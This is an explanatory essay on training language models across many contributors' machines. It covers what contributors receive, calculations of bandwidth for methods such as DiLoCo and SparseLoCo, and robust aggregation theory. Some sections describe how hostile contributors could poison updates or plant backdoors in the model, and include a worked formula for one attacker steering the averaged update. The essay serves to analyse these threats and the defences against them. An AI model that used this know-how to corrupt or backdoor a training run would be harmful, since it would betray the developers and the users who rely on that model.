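# Confidentiality and poisoning risks in distributed training across unverified contributors

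## What contributors to a shared training run receive and send

Distributed training means training one AI model on many computers at once. Every large language model depends on it, because no single chip has enough memory or speed. The computers are normally in data centres that one company owns or rents. In recent years, a handful of projects have pooled machines from many owners over the internet, and some of these projects admit anyone without checking who they are. The companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, do not work this way. Commentators attribute this to what strangers could learn from a training run, the damage they could do, slow connections and cost. How well those explanations hold up depends on what contributors (the people or organisations that lend computing power to the run) receive and what they send back.

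### A single training step

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. Together they determine which token (a word or a piece of a word) the model predicts after any given stretch of text. At each training step the chips take a batch of text, have the model predict every next token in it, and measure how far the predictions miss. This measure is the error, or loss. The chips then work out, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight moved slightly. The resulting list of slopes is the gradient, and it shows in which direction and how strongly to change each weight so that the error falls. With θ for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate (a setting that fixes the length of the step), the new weights are

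$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\, g$$

and the next batch follows. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a sense of the repetition involved. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, went through 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 steps.

Chips that share this work have to keep their weights synchronized. In an ordinary data centre they exchange updates several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Computing a gradient requires both the weights and the text, or at least a slice of the model and some processed form of the text, so a developer who distributes this computation also reveals some of the model and the text, in some form, to contributors.

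### Three ways to divide the work

Under data parallelism, every contributor holds the whole model and trains it on different text. If their batches are the same size, the average of their gradients is exactly the gradient of the combined batch. But averaging after every step takes too long over home or office connections, so internet projects let each contributor train alone for multiple steps. The contributor then sends a pseudo-gradient, which is the total change in the weights since the last exchange.

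*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the run that prompted the argument about frontier developers. The model had 72 billion weights, and each contributor trained it alone for 30 steps per round. Each step used 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so one pseudo-gradient reflected training on about 11.8 million tokens. Before sending the pseudo-gradient, the contributor's software divided it into blocks of 4,096 numbers, kept only the 64 largest in each block and rounded those to two bits. It stored the remainder locally and added most of it to the next round's update. A validator, here a program that scores submissions, chose which updates to use. All contributors then downloaded the chosen updates from online storage, averaged them and applied the average to their own copies of the model, which kept the copies identical.

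Contributors to such a run have the full weights after every round, one another's individual updates, and the learning-rate schedule, which they have to follow. They also have their assigned portions of the training data, called shards. These are already tokenized, but anyone with the tokenizer can turn them back into text. In Covenant-72B the shards included the annealing data, a selected, higher-quality mixture used for a short last phase of pre-training. It was roughly 27 per cent instructions, 20 per cent synthetic web text, 15 per cent code, 13 per cent mathematics and 25 per cent ordinary web text. Covenant AI published these proportions, but a company that wanted to keep such a recipe private would get little protection from giving each contributor only a fraction of the data. One round at the batch size above contains 5,760 sequences. If they are a random sample of the mixture, and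 the contributor can tell code from instructions, that is enough to estimate the 27 per cent share to within a little over one percentage point.

Pipeline parallelism splits the model among contributors, each of whom holds one block of consecutive layers, called a stage. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) describes what passes between stages. A contributor receives activations (the intermediate numbers that the preceding layers have computed from the text), runs them through its own layers and sends the result to the next stage. Once the last stage has computed the error, gradients of the error with respect to those activations pass back through the stages, and each contributor uses them to adjust its own layers. This suits people with modest hardware, because nobody needs enough memory for the whole model. Projects often combine pipeline parallelism with data parallelism,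 so that several contributors hold copies of the same stage, process different batches and average their weight gradients.

A contributor in the middle of the pipeline never receives the text. Dolatabadi and colleagues assume that honest parties hold the first and last layers, because those layers process the users' data and compute the loss. The contributor also never holds the full weights at any one moment, but an attacker may be able to collect them over time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who leaves and rejoins under new names until they have held every stage. If the attacker controls a share p of the machines, and the run keeps R copies of each of S stages, the chance of having held them all after T rounds of random assignment is roughly (pRT)^S while pRT is small. For a longer run, the same assumptions give an attacker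 with a thousandth of the machines about an 87 per cent chance of having held every stage after 500 rounds, if there are twenty stages with ten copies of each.

Long and colleagues want to keep the weights private so that participants can charge for use of the model, but they are content for the code and data to be public. A frontier developer would presumably want all three private, and splitting the model into stages does less to achieve that.

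The remaining arrangement is used in reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Producing scored answers, called rollouts, takes a lot of computing but little coordination, so a developer can give this work to outside contributors and compute the weight updates itself. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers' company, Prime Intellect, trained a model of 32 billion weights this way. The company computed the updates on a trusted cluster, while outside contributors generated the answers and did about four and a half times as much computing as the cluster.

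In each round, contributors downloaded the current 62 gigabytes of weights. A formula assigned each contributor mathematics and programming problems based on their address and the step number. Their machines used the model to generate answers and then checked them, running unit tests on the programs. They sent back the answers, the rewards and a compact cryptographic record of the computation, which Prime Intellect's validators could compare with their own recalculation. Because contributors sent no gradients, a saboteur could do harm only through the answers and their scores, but the weights were as exposed as in data parallelism.

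| | Data parallelism | Pipeline parallelism (a middle stage) | Outsourced rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights received | The whole model, current after every round | One block of layers | The whole model, in a new copy for each round |
| Data shards received | Yes, as tokens | No | No |
| Settings received | Learning rates, batch size, number of steps alone | Those needed to adjust its own layers | Rules for generating answers, such as length limits |
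| Activations received | None from others | From the stage before, plus activation gradients from the stage after | None from others |
| Prompts received | No | No | Yes, by assignment |
| Rewards | None | None | The contributor runs the scoring program |
| Sent back | Gradients or pseudo-gradients | Activations forward, activation gradients backward | Answers, rewards, proofs of computation |
| Example | Covenant-72B (Lidin and colleagues) | The set-up in *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi and colleagues) | INTELLECT-2 (Jaghouar and colleagues) |

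### Whose machines, and who may join

A single company can use all of these techniques across its own buildings, without outside contributors. The largest companies have a reason to do so, because it is hard to find enough electricity for a very large training run in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* illustrates a ten-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

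Writers often use the same words for one company training across its own data centres and for many parties pooling their machines, which causes confusion. Transformer's article, for example, calls the first "decentralized" training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates the two. It uses "distributed" for training across distant sites under one coordinating entity, as with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and "decentralised" for training on computers that a community provides, without a central coordinator. The distinction is useful, but the second definition is strict. Kryś and colleagues note that no project had become fully decentralised, and INTELLECT-2 had open membership but also a central orchestrator and a central training cluster. Below, "multi-site training" therefore means one company using its own data centres, and "shared run" means many parties pooling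 machines, whoever coordinates them.

Shared runs also differ in whom they admit. A whitelisted run admits only contributors whom the organisers have approved. Prime Intellect's earlier INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion weights, and Nous Research's Consilience, a model of 40 billion, were both trained this way. A permissionless run, such as Covenant-72B, lets anyone take part, though the organisers may still score or reject each piece of work. They identify each contributor by a cryptographic address, and one person can use many addresses to pose as many contributors, which is called a Sybil attack. Whitelisting deals with the problem of identity but does not guarantee that approved contributors will behave well.

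### Curious, lazy and hostile contributors

The security literature separates contributors by what they want. *DP2Guard* (2025), a design for training across industrial devices, distinguishes malicious participants from "curious-but-honest" ones, who follow the protocol but try to infer private information from what others share. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (2025) considers a curious-but-honest attacker who holds one stage of a pipeline, performs the computation correctly, and tries to reconstruct the training text from the activations passing through. Checking the quality of the work doesn't expose this attacker, because the work is correct. If someone copies the data or the weights without disturbing the run, the developer may never find out.

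Many shared runs pay contributors for computing, which gives them an incentive to fake the work, as Long (2024) points out in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*. *DICE* (2026) describes the typical fraud as copying an honest participant's update and submitting it as one's own, which may have a negligible effect on the model. Lidin and colleagues built a test for this into Covenant-72B. The validator measured how much a submission reduced the error on the contributor's assigned data and on other data, and gave a negative score if the improvement was larger on the other data. Contributors who generate rollouts might instead run a smaller model, cut answers short or pick easy problems. Jaghouar and colleagues assigned the problems so that contributors couldn't pick easy ones, and accepted an early ending only if the model itself had given the end-of-answer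 token a probability above 0.1.

Saboteurs want to change the model, and the crudest way is to disrupt training. Dolatabadi and colleagues list pipeline attackers who send constant values, random noise or old results. Errors from an early stage can grow as they pass through later ones, making honest contributors look guilty. A subtler saboteur plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Backdoors and disruption need different defences because a backdoored model can do well on every ordinary test. Researchers call a contributor Byzantine if it may send anything, whether through malice or malfunction.

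A contributor may have several of these motives at once, collecting payment for real work while keeping a copy of the data and waiting for a good moment to interfere. The survey *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) treats leakage from updates, corrupted updates and free-riding as problems of the same open system, and a developer who solved one would still have the others.

### The reasons for refusal, and who gave them

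*Permissionless Scaling*, a March 2026 newsletter post about Covenant-72B, makes the most explicit case that frontier developers will stay away from permissionless runs. Its author discussed the run with several chatbots and drafted the post with help from Anthropic's Claude. Three structural reasons came from Google's Gemini: combining gradients at internet speed takes too long, broadcasting proprietary training signals to unverified contributors breaches a company's security, and sharing high-quality annealing mixtures gives away the company's lead in data. The author worried most about another risk, "actively malicious contributions", and therefore predicted that any serious, risk-averse developer would prefer whitelisted contributors only.

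This is very weak evidence of what companies think, but its claims are quite good because each can be checked. The claim about time can be checked largely by arithmetic. The claims about signals overlap with those about data, since data is also a training signal, and both depend on how much a contributor can read or reconstruct from the items in the table. The claim about malice depends on how much influence one participant has and how well the filters work. The author remarks that 20 contributors is not many to average over, and one member of such a group does supply 5 per cent of the update. The complaint that Covenant AI considered only lazy copying as bad faith is less fair, since Lidin and colleagues also rescaled the submissions so that no single oversized update could dominate.

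Surprisingly, the list omits the weights. Under data parallelism and outsourced rollouts, contributors receive the model itself each round, so they don't need to infer anything about it from gradients. For a company that sells access to its model, exposing the weights looks like a bigger loss than revealing the proportions of an annealing mixture.

No frontier developer is known to have publicly explained why it refuses unverified contributors, so any account of the companies' motives is an inference by outsiders. The closest thing to an explanation is Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), which reports training a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States. It recommends the method because it tolerates hardware failures and can use idle or older chips, but does not discuss outside contributors. *ImportAI 449*, the newsletter that *Permissionless Scaling*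 was answering, gives no reason either. In it, Anthropic co-founder Clark observes that Covenant-72B used perhaps 160 chips, while frontier models use tens or hundreds of thousands, and calls the technology important to track.

The research organisation Epoch AI infers that frontier companies are unlikely to train over the internet because they can afford to build more efficient data centres. Part of the inefficiency comes from letting contributors train alone between exchanges. Going from one participant to eight reduces performance about as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5, and a naive extrapolation to 10,000 participants implies six times the computation for the same result. Epoch AI also estimates that the largest data centre holds less than 2 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, so a developer short of chips might still want to use other people's.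 But it could rent those under contract from known owners without opening the run to unverified contributors.

If the cost explanation is right, frontier companies would stay out of shared runs even if every contributor were honest, so we can infer almost nothing about confidentiality or sabotage from their absence. Epoch AI counts trust and a shifting mix of devices among the added difficulties of training over the internet, but believes neither will ultimately stop large runs. It considers low bandwidth the more important problem.

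## Calculations: how long it takes to combine updates over ordinary internet connections

*Permissionless Scaling* argues that gradients take too long to combine at internet speed. This is the easiest part of its case to check, because the calculation is mostly dividing file sizes by connection speeds. For the simplest training method, the claim is correct by a very large margin. Researchers have since removed most of the delay, though their methods have drawbacks.

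### Bandwidth and latency

A connection can hold up training in two ways. Bandwidth is the number of bits it carries per second. Latency is the time a message needs to arrive, however short it is. Sending S bits over a line with bandwidth b and latency ℓ takes

$$T = \ell + \frac{S}{b}$$

and a faster line shrinks only the second term.

Under data parallelism, contributors exchange few messages, but each one is very large. They share gradients once before each change to the weights, as Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains, and a gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. For a large model, the transfer time S/b is hours or days, so the total time depends almost entirely on bandwidth, and a latency of 100 milliseconds (the figure Epoch AI assumes for a business internet connection) is negligible.

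In pipeline parallelism, contributors send smaller messages, but they have to send them within every step. In a model as wide as Covenant-72B, each token's activation is a list of 8,192 numbers. At 16 bits per number, a sequence of 2,048 tokens comes to 268 million bits, which takes 4.5 seconds to send at 60 megabits per second (Mb/s), a typical home upload speed. At that size, limited bandwidth still adds more delay than latency does. But Epoch AI reports that Pluralis Research, a company that develops this kind of training, has shrunk activations up to a hundredfold. With hundredfold compression, the same sequence would take 0.045 seconds to send, less than half the latency.

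Contributors can hide most of the latency by splitting the batch into pieces, so that each stage works on one piece while another is in transit. The first piece still has to cross every boundary between stages, once forwards and once back. With twenty stages, that makes 38 crossings, which take 3.8 seconds per step regardless of bandwidth. Over the 235,000 steps of DeepSeek-V3's training, this would add about ten days, which is tolerable.

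Larger models suit pipelines better, because computation grows with the square of a model's width while activations grow only in proportion to it. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) cites a 1.3-billion-weight model that researchers trained over 200 Mb/s connections at roughly half the normal speed. Long was writing for Pluralis, which has an interest in the answer, but the figure is plausible for a model that small.

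A third way to split a model, tensor parallelism, divides individual matrix multiplications among chips. It is impractical over the internet because, by Epoch AI's count, the chips must wait for one another about four times per layer in each step. For a model with 120 layers, that makes 480 waits per step, which take 48 seconds in total at internet latency and about 4 milliseconds inside a data centre. Over 235,000 steps, the waiting alone would take more than four months. Contributors to shared runs therefore use tensor parallelism, if at all, only among chips in the same building.

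### Eight days per exchange

Epoch AI's worked example is DeepSeek-V3, trained by plain data parallelism over home connections. If each of the gradient's 671 billion numbers takes 32 bits, and each contributor has to send one full set and receive another, one exchange takes

$$\frac{2 \times 671 \times 10^{9} \times 32}{60 \times 10^{6}} \approx 716{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or a little over eight days. With one exchange for each of the 235,000 steps, that makes about 5,000 years. By the same arithmetic, the largest model that contributors could synchronize in ten minutes has about 600 million weights.

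Nobody would train this way, so the example is useful mainly as a baseline. Only four things can be changed: how often contributors exchange updates, how many numbers they send, how many bits each number takes, and whether the chips sit idle during the exchange.

### Training alone between exchanges

DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, reduces the number of exchanges by having contributors send pseudo-gradients. If R contributors each train alone for H steps from the shared weights θ, their pseudo-gradients and the average are

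$$\Delta_r^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_r^{(t)}, \qquad \bar\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Delta_r^{(t)}$$

If everyone simply subtracted this average from the old weights, they would end up with the average of all the contributors' weights. DiLoCo adds momentum, meaning that part of the previous rounds' movement carries over into the current one:

$$m^{(t)} = \beta m^{(t-1)} + \bar\Delta^{(t)}, \qquad \theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \alpha\left(\bar\Delta^{(t)} + \beta m^{(t)}\right)$$

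Here α sets the step size, and β, a number below 1, sets how much of the past movement is kept. Momentum matters quite a lot. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, trained a 512-million-weight model with eight contributors and got a final loss of 2.76 with momentum and 2.87 without it. Ordinary data parallelism reached 2.69.

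According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo's developers found that contributors could train alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, this leaves 470 exchanges of eight days each, which cuts the time spent exchanging updates from 5,000 years to about eleven.

The method's weakness is that contributors' models drift apart between exchanges. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested intervals from 1 to 300 steps. An interval of 1 did worst, but beyond that, longer intervals gave a higher loss, with a smaller increase for larger models. They also simulated the bandwidth DeepSeek-V3 would need for its chips to spend half their time computing, which was 324 gigabits per second (Gb/s) with plain data parallelism and 1.7 Gb/s with DiLoCo at 300 steps between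 exchanges. The lower figure is still 28 times the upload speed of the home connection in Epoch AI's example.

### Fewer bits and fewer numbers

A pseudo-gradient does not have to be very precise. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes replacing each 32-bit number with an 8-bit code. The software divided the range within six standard deviations of the mean into 256 equal buckets and sent each value's bucket number instead of the value itself. The recipient looked up the average value in that bucket and added at full precision, so that rounding errors didn't build up. The messages were four times smaller and were exchanged only once every 100 steps, which together gives the reported 400-fold reduction in communication.

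Precision can go much lower than 8 bits. Sarfi and colleagues found the same final loss, 2.70, with 32 bits and with 2, but training broke down at 1 bit, with a loss of 4.79. Four bits would cut the DeepSeek-V3 example from eleven years to about sixteen months.

Contributors can also leave most of the numbers out. Covenant AI did this in Covenant-72B with SparseLoCo, a method that Sarfi and colleagues developed. As Lidin and colleagues write it, each contributor r computes

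$$\Delta_r^{(t)} = \theta^{(t)} - \theta_r^{(t,H)}$$

$$\hat\Delta_r^{(t)} = Q\left(\text{Top-}k\left(\beta e_r^{(t)} + \Delta_r^{(t)}\right)\right)$$

$$e_r^{(t+1)} = \beta e_r^{(t)} + \Delta_r^{(t)} - \hat\Delta_r^{(t)}$$

and everyone then applies

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \frac{\alpha}{R}\sum_{r}\hat\Delta_r^{(t)}$$

The first line is the pseudo-gradient. In the second line, e is the remainder from earlier rounds, β is the share of it that the contributor adds back, Top-k selects the k largest values in each block, and Q rounds them. The third line gives the new remainder, including the rounding error. Researchers call this use of the remainder "error feedback".

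Error feedback lets small but persistent changes accumulate until they are large enough to send. Suppose one weight should move by d every round, and d is always too small to be among the largest values. With β = 0.95, the setting in Covenant-72B, the stored amount grows to about 8d after ten rounds and approaches 20d if it is never sent. A change that reverses direction from one round to the next mostly cancels in storage and never uses bandwidth.

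Sarfi and colleagues think the store also serves the same purpose as DiLoCo's momentum, since both accumulate past movement. The evidence for this is decent. Adding top-k selection to DiLoCo while keeping its momentum gave poor results. SparseLoCo, which dropped the shared momentum, reached a loss of 2.70 while sending about 3 per cent of the values. This was better than DiLoCo, which sent all of them (2.76), and nearly as good as data parallelism (2.69). Each SparseLoCo update was 17 megabytes, compared with 512 for DiLoCo. Choosing the values at random instead of by size raised the loss to 2.98.

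These savings overlap, so multiplying them together would overstate the total. The longer contributors train alone, the larger the share of the update they need to send. In the experiments by Sarfi and colleagues with eight contributors, the best share among those tested was about 3 per cent at 15 steps, 12.5 to 25 per cent at 50 steps, 25 per cent at 100 and 50 per cent at 250 (the last with twice as much training data). Dividing each share by the number of steps gives 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of the weights per step, with no downward trend. A project that wants the lowest loss therefore saves little traffic by exchanging less often. Most projects accept a somewhat higher loss to save more.

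Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1's method could handle a model eight times larger if contributors sent 4-bit values for only a quarter of the weights. This estimate leaves out the data needed to tell the recipient which weights the values belong to. Identifying those weights takes at least 0.8 bits per weight in the model, on top of 1 bit per weight for the values, so the saving over 8 bits is closer to 4.4-fold than eightfold. This doesn't overturn Epoch AI's conclusion that much larger runs are feasible.

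### Computing during the transfer

In the methods above, the chips stop while the updates travel. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that can avoid this wait. It divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times, so only a small part of the model is in transit at once. Contributors keep training while a fragment travels and merge the result a few steps later. Total traffic stays the same, but peak traffic is lower.

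The merged values are slightly out of date when they arrive, which limits how long the transfer may take. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) gives the recommended maximum as five steps. In its experiments with a model of 1.5 billion weights, which used the overlap without dividing the weights into fragments, training diverged after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another. The fragments therefore seem necessary for stability as well as for smoothing the traffic. The same paper found that overlapping made almost no difference at the low bandwidths it was designed for, because a very slow transfer takes much longer than five steps of computing.

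In Covenant-72B a step took 40 seconds, so five steps would cover 200 seconds of communication. It is hard to establish how long the communication actually took, and therefore whether 200 seconds would have been enough.

### The reported times of two real runs

Covenant-72B's contributors sent one value in 64. Besides its 2 bits, each value needed another 12 for its position within the block of 4,096. For 72 billion weights this comes to

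$$\frac{72 \times 10^{9}}{64} \times 14 \approx 15.8 \times 10^{9} \text{ bits}$$

or about 2 gigabytes per update. A full set of 32-bit numbers would be 288 gigabytes, which is 146 times as much and matches the compression that Lidin and colleagues report. Six-sevenths of the message consists of positions. A cleverer code could have cut these from 12 bits to about 7.4, but Lidin and colleagues found that the encoding took too much work.

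The paper reports that contributors computed for 20 minutes per round and then communicated for 70 seconds, so the chips were busy 94.5 per cent of the time. It compares this with INTELLECT-1, a model about a seventh of the size, which took 38 minutes to compute and 8.3 minutes to communicate, keeping the chips busy 82 per cent of the time. This would be an impressive improvement, but the 70-second figure doesn't fit the connection speeds stated beside it.

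Lidin and colleagues report maximum speeds of 500 Mb/s for downloading and 110 Mb/s for uploading. At 110 Mb/s, sending one 2-gigabyte update takes 143 seconds, already twice the reported total time. Each contributor must also download the other 19 updates, about 37 gigabytes, which takes another ten minutes at 500 Mb/s. The whole exchange would take more than twelve minutes, and the chips would be busy about 62 per cent of the time.

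The calculated time comes much closer to 70 seconds if the speeds were in megabytes per second, since a megabyte is eight megabits. Sending would then take 18 seconds and fetching 75, for a total of 93 seconds. That is still too long, but there were often fewer than 20 contributors, and some downloading can start before the last upload finishes.

In the SparseLoCo paper, Sarfi and colleagues also report an average of 70 seconds, in a test with a 70-billion-weight model, 20 contributors and the same limits of 500 and 110 Mb/s. They report 12 seconds for an 8-billion-weight model. If that model used the same compression, uploading one update at 110 Mb/s would take 16 seconds, so the reported time is again shorter than the calculated time. A confusion of bits and bytes is the most likely explanation, but that is a guess, and the paper doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

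INTELLECT-1's numbers are more consistent. Its contributors passed their updates around a ring. In this arrangement, each machine sends and receives nearly twice the size of one update, which is about 19 gigabytes in each direction for 10 billion weights at 8 bits and 14 contributors. Jaghouar and colleagues give link speeds between 500 Mb/s and 4 Gb/s, so combining the updates should take between 37 seconds and five minutes. They report one to seven minutes. The 8.3 minutes that Lidin and colleagues quote is an average for the largest number of participants. It is somewhat longer than the calculation suggests, but a ring is only as fast as its slowest link, and these links sometimes slowed down for no apparent reason. Prime Intellect used a program that continually measured the connections and rearranged the ring to avoid the worst ones.

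| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Steps between exchanges | 100 | 30 |
| Computing per round | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Sent by each contributor | About 19 GB | About 2 GB |
| Received by each contributor | About 19 GB | About 37 GB |
| Stated link speeds | 500 Mb/s to 4 Gb/s | 500 Mb/s down, 110 Mb/s up |
| Exchange time, calculated | 37 seconds to 5 minutes | About 12 minutes |
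| Exchange time, reported | 1 to 7 minutes, or 8.3 on average at the peak | 70 seconds |

The exchange took minutes whether the speeds were in megabytes or megabits per second, but the unit affects what Covenant-72B demonstrates. If the speeds were in megabytes, contributors needed about 4 Gb/s for downloading and 0.9 Gb/s for uploading, which is ordinary for a rented server but not for a home. That requirement is unsurprising, since each contributor was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. If the speeds were in megabits, the run worked over modest connections but wasted more than a third of its chips' time.

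The 94.5 per cent figure also depends on how slowly the contributors compute. If each had twice as many chips and finished the same work in 10 minutes, the 70 seconds would be a larger part of the round, and they would be busy just under 90 per cent of the time. A slow connection would therefore affect a developer with very fast clusters more than a hobbyist.

### The cost of adding contributors

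Covenant-72B's method becomes slow with many more than 20 contributors, because each one downloads every other contributor's update. With 1,000 contributors, each would download almost 2 terabytes per round, which takes nearly nine hours at 500 Mb/s and over an hour at 4 Gb/s. A central server could instead average the updates and send out the finished weights, which are 144 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Downloading them takes 38 minutes at 500 Mb/s or 5 minutes at 4 Gb/s, however many people take part, but everyone has to trust the server.

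Adding contributors also makes learning less efficient, and faster connections don't help with that. Charles and colleagues trained models of up to 2.4 billion weights with one, two, four and eight replicas (separate copies of the model that train alone between exchanges). The largest model's loss was 2.317 with one replica and 2.351 with eight. Loss falls so slowly with scale that even this small difference corresponds to a lot of computing.

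Epoch AI's figure of a 1.5-fold cut in computation for going from one replica to eight comes from these experiments. Its sixfold cost for 10,000 participants follows if every eightfold increase multiplies the cost by 1.5 again, since 10,000 is 8 to the power of 4.43 and 1.5 to that power is 6. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their data allows a check. With N weights and M replicas, the loss is approximately

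$$L \approx 19.226\, N^{-0.0985} M^{0.0116}$$

To cancel the effect of M, the model has to grow by a factor of M^(0.0116/0.0985). Charles and colleagues increased the training text in proportion to the model's size, N, so computation grows with the square of N. Eight replicas then need 1.6 times as much computation, close to Epoch AI's reading, but 10,000 replicas need nearly 9 times as much instead of 6.

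Both estimates for 10,000 replicas are very uncertain, because they extrapolate from eight replicas to more than a thousand times as many. The true penalty could be smaller, since it shrank as models grew. With eight replicas, the loss was 3.9 per cent higher than with ordinary data parallelism at 35 million weights, but 1.1 per cent higher at 2.4 billion. With four replicas, the penalty fell from 2 per cent to 0.3 over the same range, then stayed at 0.2 to 0.3 per cent in models of 4 and 10 billion weights, so the improvement may level off. Newer methods also help. With 32 contributors and 50 steps between exchanges, Sarfi and colleagues got a loss of 2.88 from SparseLoCo and 2.93 from DiLoCo. But data parallelism reached 2.69, and the gap was considerably wider than with eight contributors.

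The claim that combining updates takes too long is wrong for models of about 70 billion weights on good commercial connections, and probably for larger ones too. It is still right for home connections and the largest models. With Covenant-72B's settings, sending the updates for DeepSeek-V3 at 60 Mb/s would take over seven months, not counting downloads. Where the methods do work, a slow connection means spending more on chips, which a company that already spends heavily on them has good reason to avoid.

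### Private lines between a company's own sites

Such a company can buy a better connection. Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt study describes a hypothetical network of 23 data centres in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of private optical fibre. The data centres would train a model of 72 trillion weights, over a hundred times the size of DeepSeek-V3, and exchange full gradients after every step without any of the remedies above.

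Each step takes about 5 seconds to compute, and Epoch AI wants the exchange of gradients to add no more than 5 per cent, or 250 milliseconds. Light in fibre takes 5 microseconds per kilometre, so the latency around the network is 24 milliseconds. If each link carries 6 petabits per second, the exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, including latency. That bandwidth is a hundred million times that of the home connection in the earlier example. Even so, Epoch AI estimates the network would cost $410 million, compared with $90 billion for building the data centres and $150 billion for the servers.

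These are estimates for a network that nobody has built, and permits for so much fibre could be harder to get than the money. But the difference is so large that even big errors would not change the conclusion. Private fibre adds less than 1 per cent to the construction cost, while going from one replica to eight over slow connections requires the equivalent of 50 or 60 per cent more computing. Distance is clearly not the reason frontier developers don't work with outsiders. Nvidia has already tested training a 340-billion-weight model between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI.

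Google has developed the low-bandwidth methods for its own use. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) divides a model into 24 fragments and sends one per step while training continues, which takes about a hundredth of the bandwidth of data parallelism. Its main innovation is that clusters don't have to wait for the slowest one. A central program waits for a short grace period, then merges whatever updates have arrived, giving more weight to clusters that have processed more data. In a test that mixed two generations of Google's chips, the clusters were busy 84 per cent of the time when they all waited for the slowest. Merging without waiting raised this to 100 per cent but made the model worse, and adding the grace period restored the model's quality without slowing training.

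With eight clusters, models of up to 9 billion weights did about as well on standard benchmarks as models trained by data parallelism. This looks better than the results of Charles and colleagues, but benchmark scores are a coarser measure than loss and can hide a 1 per cent difference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, reports that Google's 12-billion-weight run across four American regions used links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. If that is correct, Google's connections were not much faster than INTELLECT-1's best ones. A frontier developer therefore has the technique to train over commercial internet links, and has used it on machines it controls.

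### Rollouts

In reinforcement learning, contributors download far more data than they upload. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes at 4 bytes per token, roughly 1/50,000 the size of one of Covenant-72B's compressed updates. INTELLECT-2's 62 gigabytes of weights take about 17 minutes to download at 500 Mb/s and 2.3 hours at 60 Mb/s.

Contributors can keep working while they download, because reinforcement learning tolerates answers from a slightly outdated model. Epoch AI says a lag of two to five steps is common. Jaghouar and colleagues consider reinforcement learning inherently well suited to scattered machines for the same reason. Answers from a model that is too far out of date would still eventually do harm. Nothing is averaged across contributors, so the learning penalty that Charles and colleagues measured doesn't arise. If slow connections were the main obstacle,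 rollouts would be the first work for a frontier developer to hand to outsiders, but the developer would have to send them the model's full weights.

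## Theory: what can be proved about updates from strangers

Faster connections don't stop a contributor from sending false updates. Ordinary data parallelism, DiLoCo and SparseLoCo all average what contributors send, so any one contributor can shift the average by any amount unless the coordinator restricts the updates first. Theoretical results on how much such restrictions can achieve are fairly encouraging for runs whose participants are known and hold similar data, but much less so for permissionless runs.

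### One contributor against an average

Suppose n contributors send updates V₁ to Vₙ, and the last of them wants the average to equal some value U. As Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, point out, this contributor only has to send

$$V_n = nU - (V_1 + \dots + V_{n-1})$$

Suppose one of n contributors is an attacker who knows the sum of the honest updates and wants the average to equal U. The attacker sends nU minus that sum. When the coordinator adds up all the updates, the honest ones cancel and leave nU, and dividing by n gives U. This works for any weighted average that gives the attacker's update a nonzero weight. Adding honest contributors doesn't prevent it, because the attacker can send a larger update to compensate.

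The formula requires the attacker to know the other updates, and Blanchard and colleagues assume the attacker does. An attacker who can't see them could estimate their sum by computing one honest update and multiplying it by n − 1. This estimate is close if everyone trains on similar data.

In a numerical example, 20 contributors each send an update for a single weight. Nineteen are honest and send 0.91, 0.92 and so on up to 1.09, which average 1. The attacker wants the plain average of all 20 updates to be −5, so it sends 20 × (−5) − 19 = −119. The table compares the plain average with the median and with the average after scaling every update to the median size.

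| Rule | All 20 honest | One attacker sends −119 | Eleven attackers send −119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.00 | −5.00 | −65.0 |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.995 | −119 |
| Scale to the median size, then average | 1.00 | 0.90 | −11.9 |

The median barely moves, because the attacker counts as one low value whether that value is −119 or −119 million. Scaling turns −119 into about −1, so the attacker cancels one honest contributor and shortens the step by a tenth. Covenant-72B's validator used a form of this scaling. Both rules fail when most contributors are dishonest, because eleven attackers can set both the median and the size to which everyone else's update is scaled.

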